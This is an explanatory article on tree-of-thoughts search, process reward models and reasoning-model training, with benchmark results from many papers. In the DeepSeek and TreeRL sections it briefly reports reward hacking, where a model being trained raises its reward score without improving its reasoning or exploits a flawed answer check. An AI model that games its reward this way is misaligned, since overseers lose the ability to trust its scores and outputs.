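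Two other runs support the headline figure. A rerun after publication solved 69% of the puzzles, according to *tree of thoughts llm*, Princeton NLP's documentation for the official code. The developers attribute the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output. Wang, Jain and colleagues independently tested the same 100 puzzles and got 76%. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance with only 100 puzzles.

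Both groups also used different models for proposing and evaluating, with these success rates on the Game of 24:

| Proposer | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | not reported |

Replacing the proposer with a weaker model hurts performance far more than replacing the evaluator, so the main bottleneck in this game is generating good thoughts. The evaluator still matters, because performance dropped steeply when Wang, Jain and colleagues pruned at random, and it also fell when they asked for one verdict per thought instead of three. But a cheap evaluator was nearly as good as an expensive one. With GPT-4 in both roles, their 100 puzzles cost $159.87, or $1.60 each, about twice what Yao and colleagues had reported. With GPT-3.5 as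 the evaluator, they cost $33.53, or $0.34 each, and 72% were solved, which beats the 100 chains on both cost and accuracy.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, however, self-consistency beat tree of thoughts by a considerable margin, because the model rarely proposed the right move and search could not make up for that.

The advantage nearly disappeared on more ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues tried a simple version of the method on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Accuracy rose from 86% with chain of thought to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. These differences of four questions and one question are too small to separate from noise. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may not need deliberate search for tasks it already does well.

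Weak evaluation may be another reason. Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether finished answers were correct. On GSM8K it accepted 99% of the right answers but recognised only 16% of the wrong ones. On the harder MATH benchmark it recognised 46% of the wrong ones. Errors in a half-finished word problem are unlikely to be much easier to spot. In the Game of 24, however, the evaluator can try the few combinations that remain. The finding that evaluation is not the bottleneck holds for this puzzle, but there is little reason to extend it to reasoning in general.

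The puzzle is also unusually well suited to pruning. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) measured its width, a term from classical planning for roughly how many facts about a state a search must track together to find a solution. The widths were low, averaging 1.74 and never exceeding 3. A search that exploits this structure could discard 88.2% of the states on average. Later algorithms have improved on the original search. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24 with 15,300 tokens. It took the better of two runs and still used fewer tokens than tree of thoughts did in the same comparison.

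### What search theory guarantees

Classical search theory defines a problem by three things: a starting state, a successor function that lists the states reachable from any given state, and a goal test. Many algorithms then rank each state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the cost still to come, as in the blocks example. Besides A\*'s guarantee of the cheapest solution when h never overestimates, some faster algorithms guarantee one that is at most, say, 10% more expensive. Sharon translated tree of thoughts into these terms and found that each part departs from what the proofs assume.

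The successor function should return the same complete list each time, but GPT-4 returns a random selection, which may never include the right move. The path cost g is zero in all three of Yao and colleagues' tasks. The heuristic estimates the chance of success rather than the remaining distance. Sharon gives a conversion, −log h, under which a state with a 50% chance of success gets a cost of 0.69 and one with a 10% chance gets 2.30. The converted estimate can be added to a path cost, but it is no more accurate than before. Nobody has a bound on the error in GPT-4's estimates, and the optimality proofs do not apply without one.

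As in any beam search, pruning can also remove the only path to a solution. Sharon notes that in the writing task the program discards plans because they rank lower, not because they are invalid. There is no formal criterion for a good passage that could justify discarding them.

Optimality hardly matters in the Game of 24, because every solution has exactly three equations. It matters more that the search is sound, meaning that every answer it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists. A final arithmetic check would make the search sound. To be complete, the search would have to list every legal move and keep every state that might still lead to a solution. There are at most 3,888 paths, so a computer can do that almost instantly without a language model.

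In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) criticise methods like tree of thoughts for being inefficient and giving up soundness and completeness. They instead have the language model write code for the successor function and the goal test, which a conventional search algorithm then runs. On four search problems, including the Game of 24, this solved every instance in the datasets with only a few calls to the model. Tree of thoughts made over 20,000 calls to solve 74 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles. However, the code-based approach only works when the rules and the goal can be written as a program, which is easy for arithmetic but not possible for the coherence of a story.

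## What did planning algorithms and trained evaluators add?

Tree of thoughts used simple search algorithms and got every score from a prompted model. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers changed both parts. Some introduced planning algorithms, outside feedback or ways to merge branches, and others trained reward models to judge individual steps. Newer models have since outperformed the ones in these experiments, so the reported results are now only of historical interest. The experiments also tested how accurate an evaluator has to be before search is worth the extra computation.

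### Simulation, feedback and merging

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, one of the four papers from May 2023, introduces reasoning via planning (RAP). The same model proposes actions and, with a different prompt, predicts the resulting states. MCTS uses these predictions to plan. In Blocksworld, a benchmark of puzzles like the earlier block tower, an action is a move and a state describes which block stands on which. In a word problem, an action is a sub-question and a state lists the values worked out so far.

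A step's score can combine the probability the model assigned to the action, the agreement among several sampled answers to a sub-question, the model's evaluation of the step, and a hand-written rule, such as counting the goal conditions met.

With 20 rounds of RAP's search, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 64% of 201 Blocksworld puzzles that needed two, four or six moves. With chain of thought it solved about 3%, and GPT-4 with chain of thought solved about 48%. RAP used a program that listed the legal moves and compared each predicted state with the goal, which the chain-of-thought runs lacked. The advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, where no such check is available. Ten rounds of RAP solved 48.6% of the problems, or 51.6% with the answers from all ten pooled, while voting over ten chains of thought solved 46.8%.

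A simulated state is only as reliable as the model's prediction. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, used real feedback instead. In their method, LATS, a node holds the question, the actions taken so far and what the environment returned, such as a web page or an error message. The program scores the node after that feedback arrives, using

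V = λ · LM + (1 − λ) · SC

where LM is the model's rating of the attempt, SC is higher when the model proposes the same action repeatedly from the same state, and λ sets the balance. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% alone and 92.7% with LATS. It reached 91.0% with Reflexion, a method that keeps revising a single attempt using feedback and written reflections. LATS solved only about three more problems than Reflexion, so most of the gain did not require a tree. The difference was larger with GPT-3.5, which solved 83.8% with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion. Each node in the LATS tree was a complete program, scored by the share of tests it passed, which the model had written itself.

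On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, removing the model's ratings lowered LATS's accuracy far more than removing its written reflections. Accuracy was 63% with the full method, 58% without the reflections and 37% without the ratings. In this experiment, the program received feedback on whether each answer was right, which is rarely possible in real use. LATS also has to be able to return to earlier states, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A program can do this by resending an old prompt, but not if it needs to undo an action such as sending an email.

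Branches of a tree never rejoin, so a good idea in one can't be combined with a good idea in another. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by letting a thought build on several earlier ones. To sort a long list of digits, its program splits the list into pieces, has the model sort each piece several times, keeps the version of each with the fewest errors, and has the model merge them. An error is a pair of neighbouring digits in the wrong order, or a digit added or lost. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the output is 0, 1, 3, there is one error because a 3 is missing.

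When sorting lists of 128 digits, GPT-3.5 made about 62% fewer errors at the median with graph of thoughts than with tree of thoughts, at more than 31% lower cost. On lists of 32 digits, the improvement over the cheaper of two tree versions was negligible. Much of the benefit comes from splitting a large task into small ones, as in least-to-most prompting. A person has to design the splitting and merging for each kind of task.

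In each of these main results, a program supplied part of the score by checking whether a goal was met, running tests or counting errors. A program cannot check unfinished mathematical reasoning in ordinary prose this way, so researchers trained reward models to score it.

### Training an evaluator to judge steps

A process reward model usually outputs the probability that each step is correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is trained much like an outcome reward model, except that the labels apply at the end of each step.

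The best-known labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral in solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which kept the work manageable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives another reason to stop there, since the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous.

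Training therefore usually maximises the probability that the model assigns to the true position of the first error. Suppose the third step of a solution is the first wrong one, and the model gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 of being correct. The probability it assigns to the true position is then 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.65, and training increases it.

Labels are most informative when the current evaluator is mistaken. Lightman and colleagues therefore mostly showed their labellers solutions that the evaluator rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

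They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which penalises longer solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while four steps at 0.90 each give 0.66. Using the lowest step probability as the score would reverse that ranking.

Their evaluator chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when selecting from up to 1,860 samples per problem. It clearly beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 newer exam questions with 100 samples each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them. Training on step labels again gave better results.

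Lightman and colleagues also saw a benefit for alignment, because training on step labels directly rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of just a right answer. In their experiments, this safer kind of training was also more accurate. But they only used the evaluator to choose among finished solutions, which is easier than deciding which unfinished ones to discard.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with completions sampled from each reasoning step. A program checks how many of them reach the known answer. The step's soft label is the share that do, and its hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

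Take a problem that appears in OpenAI's labelling interface. A fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the numerator, x, is 14. Suppose a model writes eight completions from each of three possible next steps:

| Step | Completions that reach 14 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7), correct | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5x = 6x − 7, wrong | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
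| 5x = 3x − 7, wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step gets a hard label of 1 because one completion corrected the mistake. More completions make this more likely. If 5% of completions recover from a wrong step, its hard label will be 1 about 19% of the time with four completions and 34% with eight. A correct step can also get a hard label of 0. If the rest of the problem is so hard that only 10% of completions succeed, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

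Wang and colleagues checked their labels against their own hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels from four completions matched the hand labels 86% of the time, but accuracy fell with more completions. They attribute the decline to wrong steps that were labelled 1.

Rollout labels also measure something different from human labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out that training on rollout labels essentially produces a value model, which estimates the chance of eventual success. A true but useless step may deserve a good label for correctness and a poor one for value. Value is arguably the better guide for search, which has to pick branches that are likely to succeed, but someone checking the reasoning itself needs to know whether each step is correct.

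The automatic labels worked fairly well for choosing among 256 solutions. On the same 500 MATH problems, a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 44.5% with Math-Shepherd, 40.4% with an outcome reward model and 39.4% with voting. With DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, Math-Shepherd beat voting by only 1.6 points.

The evaluator also has to be strong enough for the model it judges. When a small reward model judged solutions from a larger model, the results were worse than with voting. Mistral 7B initially did better with Math-Shepherd than with voting (37.3% against 35.1%), but after reinforcement learning improved the model, voting did better (42.3% against 41.1%). Wang and colleagues concluded that the original evaluator was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

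### How accurate must the evaluator be?

Small error rates compound when a search prunes at every level. If the evaluator keeps the right branch 90% of the time at each level, the branch survives six levels with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To raise that probability to 90%, the evaluator would have to keep the right branch 98.3% of the time. Choosing among finished solutions requires only one round of judgment.

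In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate an evaluator needs to be by controlling its accuracy. Their generator, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, wrote database queries and Python solutions to GSM8K problems. A simulated evaluator that had the right answers returned the true score with a set probability and otherwise inverted it, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The researchers compared best-of-N with five samples, up to ten rounds of correction, and a version of MCTS.

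Tree search did consistently worse than the other two methods when the evaluator returned the true score 80% of the time or less. It took the lead only at about 90%. (This is the share of true scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the chance of keeping the right branch in the calculation above.)

The language models they tested as evaluators mostly fell short of this level. Shown one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-3.5 preferred the correct one 64 to 72% of the time, depending on the benchmark. CodeLlama's errors were often elementary. In half of 50 misjudged pairs, it had preferred a query that would not even run. Running the programs and showing the evaluator the results helped a great deal, especially on the two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird:

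| GPT-3.5 as evaluator, with program results | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct program in a pair | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Problems solved with best-of-N | 67.0% | 22.3% | 47.6% |
| Problems solved with tree search | 66.0% | 22.7% | 51.0% |
| **With a perfect evaluator instead** | | | |
| Problems solved with best-of-N | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Problems solved with tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% |

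The five-point gain on Spider with a perfect evaluator is the only statistically significant difference between best-of-N and tree search in this table. On GSM8K, tree search was so slow that the researchers ran it on 100 problems instead of 500. On Bird, GPT-3.5 with program results took about 18 seconds per question with best-of-N and 263 seconds with tree search.

In at least half of the cases where best-of-N succeeded and tree search failed, bad scores caused the failure. Once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search kept extending it and tried little else.

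GPT-4 Turbo was an exception to the conclusion that models of the time were too inaccurate. It preferred the correct GSM8K program in 93.8% of pairs, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full comparison because of its cost. The incorrect programs also came from a much weaker model, which probably made them easier to recognise. Better evaluators have appeared since, so the test's accuracy threshold is more useful than its results for particular models. That threshold comes from short programs, though, and may be higher for long arguments.

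### Why sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search guided by an imperfect evaluator lost its advantage as the computation budget grew. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. The evaluators were a value model trained on final answers and a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

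The researchers used beam search over reasoning steps. In the main experiment, the program generated eight candidates for every path it kept. The researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions, at the same number of finished solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 points with one finished solution, but it was behind with 16 and about five points behind with 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model with only four solutions. The following table gives search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, using DeepSeekMath. In the last two rows, the training data excluded the level being tested.

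| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
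| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, the value model's deficit grows steadily with difficulty, while the process reward model's peaks at level 4. The deficits are larger on unfamiliar problems, though the process reward model's changes by only 1.3 points at level 5. These results are a problem for search, which is supposed to save the most wasted sampling on hard problems. The process reward model's poor results may partly reflect its training data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy, with some labels missing.

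A simple model shows how repeated sampling can catch up with search. If each independent solution to a problem has a 5% chance of being right, 32 solutions will include a right one 81% of the time. Now suppose that, on 40% of such problems, the evaluator guiding the search discards every sound path at some early step. The search's coverage then can't exceed 60%, however many paths it keeps, and repeated sampling passes that ceiling at 18 solutions. In practice, keeping more paths lowers the risk of discarding all the sound ones, but in these experiments it didn't lower the risk fast enough to stop sampling from catching up.

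Yu and colleagues traced the failures of the value-model search. In 77 to 89% of them, the model had generated at least one sound path at every step, but at some step the evaluator had discarded every sound one. The evaluator made this error most often where sound paths were rare. When the model generated more candidates for the first step, up to 256, more problems had a sound candidate, but the evaluator's success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

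The 77 to 89% range may be somewhat too high. A path counted as sound if any of 4 rollouts on GSM8K, or any of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. Like Math-Shepherd's hard labels, this test can pass a wrong step when a rollout happens to recover from it.

The comparison also has two opposing biases. It favors search by ignoring that search writes eight candidates for each path it keeps, so one finished solution takes roughly as much text as eight independent ones. If both methods generated the same amount of text, search's early lead would be smaller and repeated sampling would overtake it sooner. Coverage, however, favors repeated sampling because it counts right answers that nobody may be able to pick out. That is fair only where a program can identify the right answer, as in the Game of 24 or with formal proofs.

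Yu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the evaluator's influence, measuring how often a sound path survived a round of selection. The first was to choose paths partly at random while still favouring high scores, as Xie and colleagues had done in 2023. This raised the survival rate by 1.6 to 11.8 points across four test settings. The second was to complete each candidate once and score the finished solution, which raised the rate by 1.7 to 6.0 points when the program relied on that score alone. Yu and colleagues did not establish how many more problems either method would solve.

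### Choosing between search and sampling

The best use of a fixed amount of computation depends on how hard the problem is. When search produced a single finished solution, it helped most at difficulty levels 2 to 4. Yu and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Snell, Lee and colleagues on the optimal use of test-time compute also found the largest benefits on moderately difficult problems. A few plain samples usually solve an easy problem, so guidance adds little. On a very hard problem, the model rarely proposes a good step, and the evaluator often fails to recognise one when it does.

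A compute-optimal system would therefore choose a method for each problem. If a program can check finished answers and the budget allows dozens of attempts, Yu and colleagues' results favour independent samples. If the system can return only one answer and nothing can check it, there is a stronger case for guided search on problems of medium difficulty. Best-of-N with the same evaluator is still the first alternative to try, because it did about as well as tree search in Chen and colleagues' tests with real evaluators and took far less time. The system would also have to estimate each problem's difficulty before choosing a method, whereas problems in MATH are already labelled by difficulty.

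### Newer step evaluators

Recent work has tried to improve step evaluators without paying for more human labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes evaluators that write out their reasoning about each step before scoring it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a judge without any step labels. The model writes its reasoning, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the final answer, but it is rewarded only for getting the last verdict right. The paper reports that this can also improve step checking, because inspecting the steps helps the model judge the answer. This argument is weaker when the model can judge the answer without inspecting the steps, for instance by solving the problem again.

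*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model is a learned judge that is opaque and open to gaming. It instead has a program check each step against the declared input and output types of the operation used. This check is reliable for what it covers, but a step can have the right type and still be false. The paper also cites 2026 work by Kamoi and colleagues that trains step evaluators using formal verification tools instead of human annotation.

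*VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models remain vulnerable to biased labels and to text unlike their training data. The second weakness also appeared on the unfamiliar problems in Yu and colleagues' work. The 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* still lists reliable validation and the comparison of methods at equal budgets among the field's main open problems.

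## Did reasoning models make external search unnecessary?

In the systems described so far, an outside program manages the search tree and usually relies on an evaluator to judge unfinished reasoning. Starting in 2024, researchers trained models to explore, notice mistakes and backtrack within one long chain of thought, so the models need neither the program nor the evaluator when answering. These reasoning models now do much of what external search was designed to do. But researchers still use search trees during training to help decide which reasoning steps to reward, and some deployed systems run several chains of thought in parallel.

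### Written-out searches as training data

Most text that models learn from shows finished solutions without the false starts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that such text gives a model no chance to learn how to recover from a mistake. They tested this on Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24. In their version, the player combines four numbers to reach a target between 10 and 100.

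*Stream of Search* ran 12 conventional search strategies, all variants of breadth-first or depth-first search, on 500,000 problems and saved each search as text, including the dead ends. Only 57% of the searches found a solution.

In one of their examples, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The text lists five possible first moves, starting with 74 − 44 = 30, and five second moves for each. After 74 − 44 = 30, one of the second moves is 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12, but the search works through the other four first moves before it returns to this pair and writes 30 − 12 = 18. By then it has listed 30 intermediate states, while a solution without the search takes three lines.

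The researchers trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the searches and another on direct solutions to the same number of problems. On new problems, the first model solved 51.27% and the second 25.73%, even though the first had seen far fewer correct solutions. The first model also had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two arithmetic errors per search. However, a problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output, so the first model could try many paths while the second committed to one. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use extra computation, but it doesn't show that the first model's individual guesses are better than the second's.

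Further training that rewarded correct answers added five or six percentage points. The retrained models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, which is modest evidence that they did more than imitate those strategies. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), inserts steps from a correct solution into failed searches, which gives the model examples of how a search could have recovered.

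This approach needs a conventional program that can already search the problem, and most questions have no such program. Gandhi and colleagues expected external methods such as tree of thoughts to stay more efficient in the short term, but thought learned search might do better in the long run. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, about five months later.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

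*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. It adds that process reward models, beam search and MCTS had not produced general reasoning comparable to o1's. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published a method that reached similar scores.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The prompt only asked it to reason before answering. For each question, the training program samples a group of answers and checks the final results with fixed rules. It then gives answer i the advantage

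Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the first kind of answer more likely and those in the second less likely. This algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't require anyone to judge unfinished reasoning.

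Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought became much longer. It began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches, although the prompt did not include instructions to do this and the reward did not score it. In one example, it stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait", and starts again from the original equation. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model has to learn to disregard it, whereas a search program can leave it out of the next prompt.

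Long reasoning achieved far more than repeated short answers had. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3% on AIME with one answer and 13.4% with a vote over 64 answers. R1-Zero scored 71.0% and 86.7% respectively. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap is too large for voting to close. Voting still added almost 16 points to R1-Zero's score, so sampling many answers remained useful. DeepSeek's final model, R1, had additional training that made its reasoning more readable. It scored 79.8% with one answer, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

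Other models could also learn these habits by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared while training R1, and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. As in Stream of Search, the fine-tuned model learned from text that contained exploration, but here another language model had written most of the text.

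### Why search failed for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had also tried MCTS, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps and searched over those steps using a value model. It then trained both models on the answers the search had found. It planned to repeat this cycle so that better models would produce better searches.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. First, text allows exponentially more continuations than a game like chess. Limiting the number of extensions per node kept the search manageable but could trap it in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Second, the quality of the result depends on the value model, which guides every step of the search. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that judged individual steps well, and without one the cycle could not keep improving.

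Process reward models had three problems. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to raise its score without improving its reasoning, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged that they added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

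DeepSeek's explanations for its failures fit the evaluator errors that Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured. But they are one team's account of early attempts, without scores, search budgets or a comparison at equal computation, so the fault could lie with the methods or with DeepSeek's versions of them. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't rule out using these methods to produce good reasoning models, and it says MCTS can improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand. Some of its obstacles also came from using a trained evaluator, which later methods avoid.

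### How a tree changes reinforcement learning

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a chain takes a pointless detour and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the detour too. A tree makes it possible to reward individual steps.

Researchers had mostly used trees to guide answers or to prepare fixed training data, such as preference pairs. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, instead built new trees throughout training, using the model as it stood at the time:

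1. The model writes several complete answers to a problem.
2. The program finds tokens that the model had considered unlikely when it wrote them, and has it write new endings from those points. The endings share the text before the fork, so the model generates that text only once.
3. A rule checks every final answer.
4. The value of a step, V, is the share of the endings below it that are right.
5. The program compares each step's value with the average for the whole problem and with the value of its parent, the step before it.

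The reward for a step s is

R(s) = [(V(s) − V(root)) + (V(s) − V(parent))] / √n

where V(root) is the average over all answers to the problem and n is the number of endings below the step. Dividing by √n keeps a shared step from counting too heavily, since it appears in several training sequences.

Suppose a problem has eight endings, four of them right. Steps A and B are alternative first steps, and A1 and A2 are alternative ways to continue from A:

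| Step | Right endings | V(s) | V(s) − V(root) | V(s) − V(parent) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A1 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| A2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With the same eight answers, GRPO would give +1 to every token of the correct answer that passes through A2. The tree instead gives step A2 a negative reward because its sibling A1 led to right answers more often. But the values are noisy with so few endings. A step that succeeds half the time will lead to two right endings out of two a quarter of the time.

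Math-Shepherd also labelled steps by completing the solution from each one, but then trained a separate reward model on the labels. Here the values come directly from the current model's own answers. Hou and colleagues call these values inherently resistant to reward hacking. They are resistant in that the model has no learned step scores to exploit, but it could still exploit a flawed check of the final answer.

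### Do the trees help?

Later, *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) brought MCTS itself into training, and *BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used trees to teach models to reason more briefly. The table compares each method with training on independent chains. Each row averages over a different set of benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

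| Experiment | Model size | Before | Independent chains | Trees | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 14 billion | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% | Similar amount of generated text, more training for trees |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 61.70% | 61.78% | 62.95% | 326 GPU hours for chains, 330 for trees |
| Parascandolo and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 68.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 32 answers per question for both |

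In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the trees produced 30 answers per problem with about as much generated text as 16 independent chains. In a separate test on difficult problems, trees of this size included a correct answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 52.4% for independent chains, but the trees used 12% more tokens. Conventional MCTS did worse than independent chains with the same amount of computation, which is consistent with DeepSeek's experience.

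However, when the researchers trained on only 16 of the tree's answers per problem, average accuracy was about 41.3%, no better than with independent chains. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the extra training answers that sharing text yields, which take more computation to train on. Step rewards alone did not produce the gain. Generating the trees was also about half as fast, because software for running language models is not optimised for branching.

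Wu and colleagues started with a model that had already had 24,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and was improving very slowly. Building one search tree for a very hard problem took about 18 minutes, so they searched only on problems the model rarely solved and stored correct solutions for reuse. Ordinary MCTS starts from the root in every round, but their version compares all the unexpanded states in the tree and continues from the most promising one. If the search finds no correct answer, the model learns from the wrong answer it was most confident in.

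With almost equal GPU hours, training on trees scored 1.2 points higher than training on independent chains. Extending the training on independent chains to 1,883 GPU hours raised its score to only 62.02%. But a basic version of the tree method scored 60.27%, lower than the starting model, and reached 62.95% only after a series of refinements. The researchers evaluated those refinements on the same benchmarks as the final model, so part of the gain could come from choices that happened to suit these tests. They also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency, but this compares their 330 GPU hours with the 24,000 used to train the starting model, which their method also needed.

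Parascandolo and colleagues' method first samples eight answers and takes the shortest correct one. It then finds the point in that answer where the model was most uncertain about the next token and generates eight new endings from there. It repeats this branching step until it has done it three times, for a total of 32 answers. The comparison method, DAPO, is an improved version of GRPO that also penalises overlong answers.

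The clearest benefit was shorter reasoning. The model trained with trees used an average of 856 tokens per question, compared with 1,147 for DAPO. Its accuracy was 1.4 points higher, a small difference given standard deviations across repeated tests of 0.9 for trees and 0.8 for DAPO. The reduction in length depended on choosing the shortest correct answer. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, branching at the most uncertain point anywhere in the tree produced answers about as long as DAPO's.

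The same researchers also trained a model with TreeRL, and it scored 74.8%, below DAPO's 77.4%. TreeRL's lead over independent chains may therefore not hold against a stronger baseline. However, TreeRL's competitors ran this test, using published settings and a different model.

All three experiments use the tree only during training, and the finished model answers with a single chain. The evidence so far suggests that trees modestly improve training, mainly by helping a model learn more from the text it generates and reason more briefly. Work on trees continues. *OPTS-TTPO* (September 2026) combines tree search with reinforcement learning and cites several related methods, including some for agents that act in software environments.

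### Parallel reasoning in deployed models

Some deployed systems explore several lines of reasoning at once. The best-documented example is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, it generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. Google also trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques to use longer reasoning paths. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind researcher Jack Rae describing parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". This would distinguish Deep Think from self-consistency and best-of-N, in which the samples do not influence each other.

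Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares Deep Think with the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% to Pro's 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, and 87.6% to Pro's 74.2% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. These gains can't be attributed to parallel reasoning alone, because Deep Think also had extra training, including on a curated set of solutions to mathematics problems.

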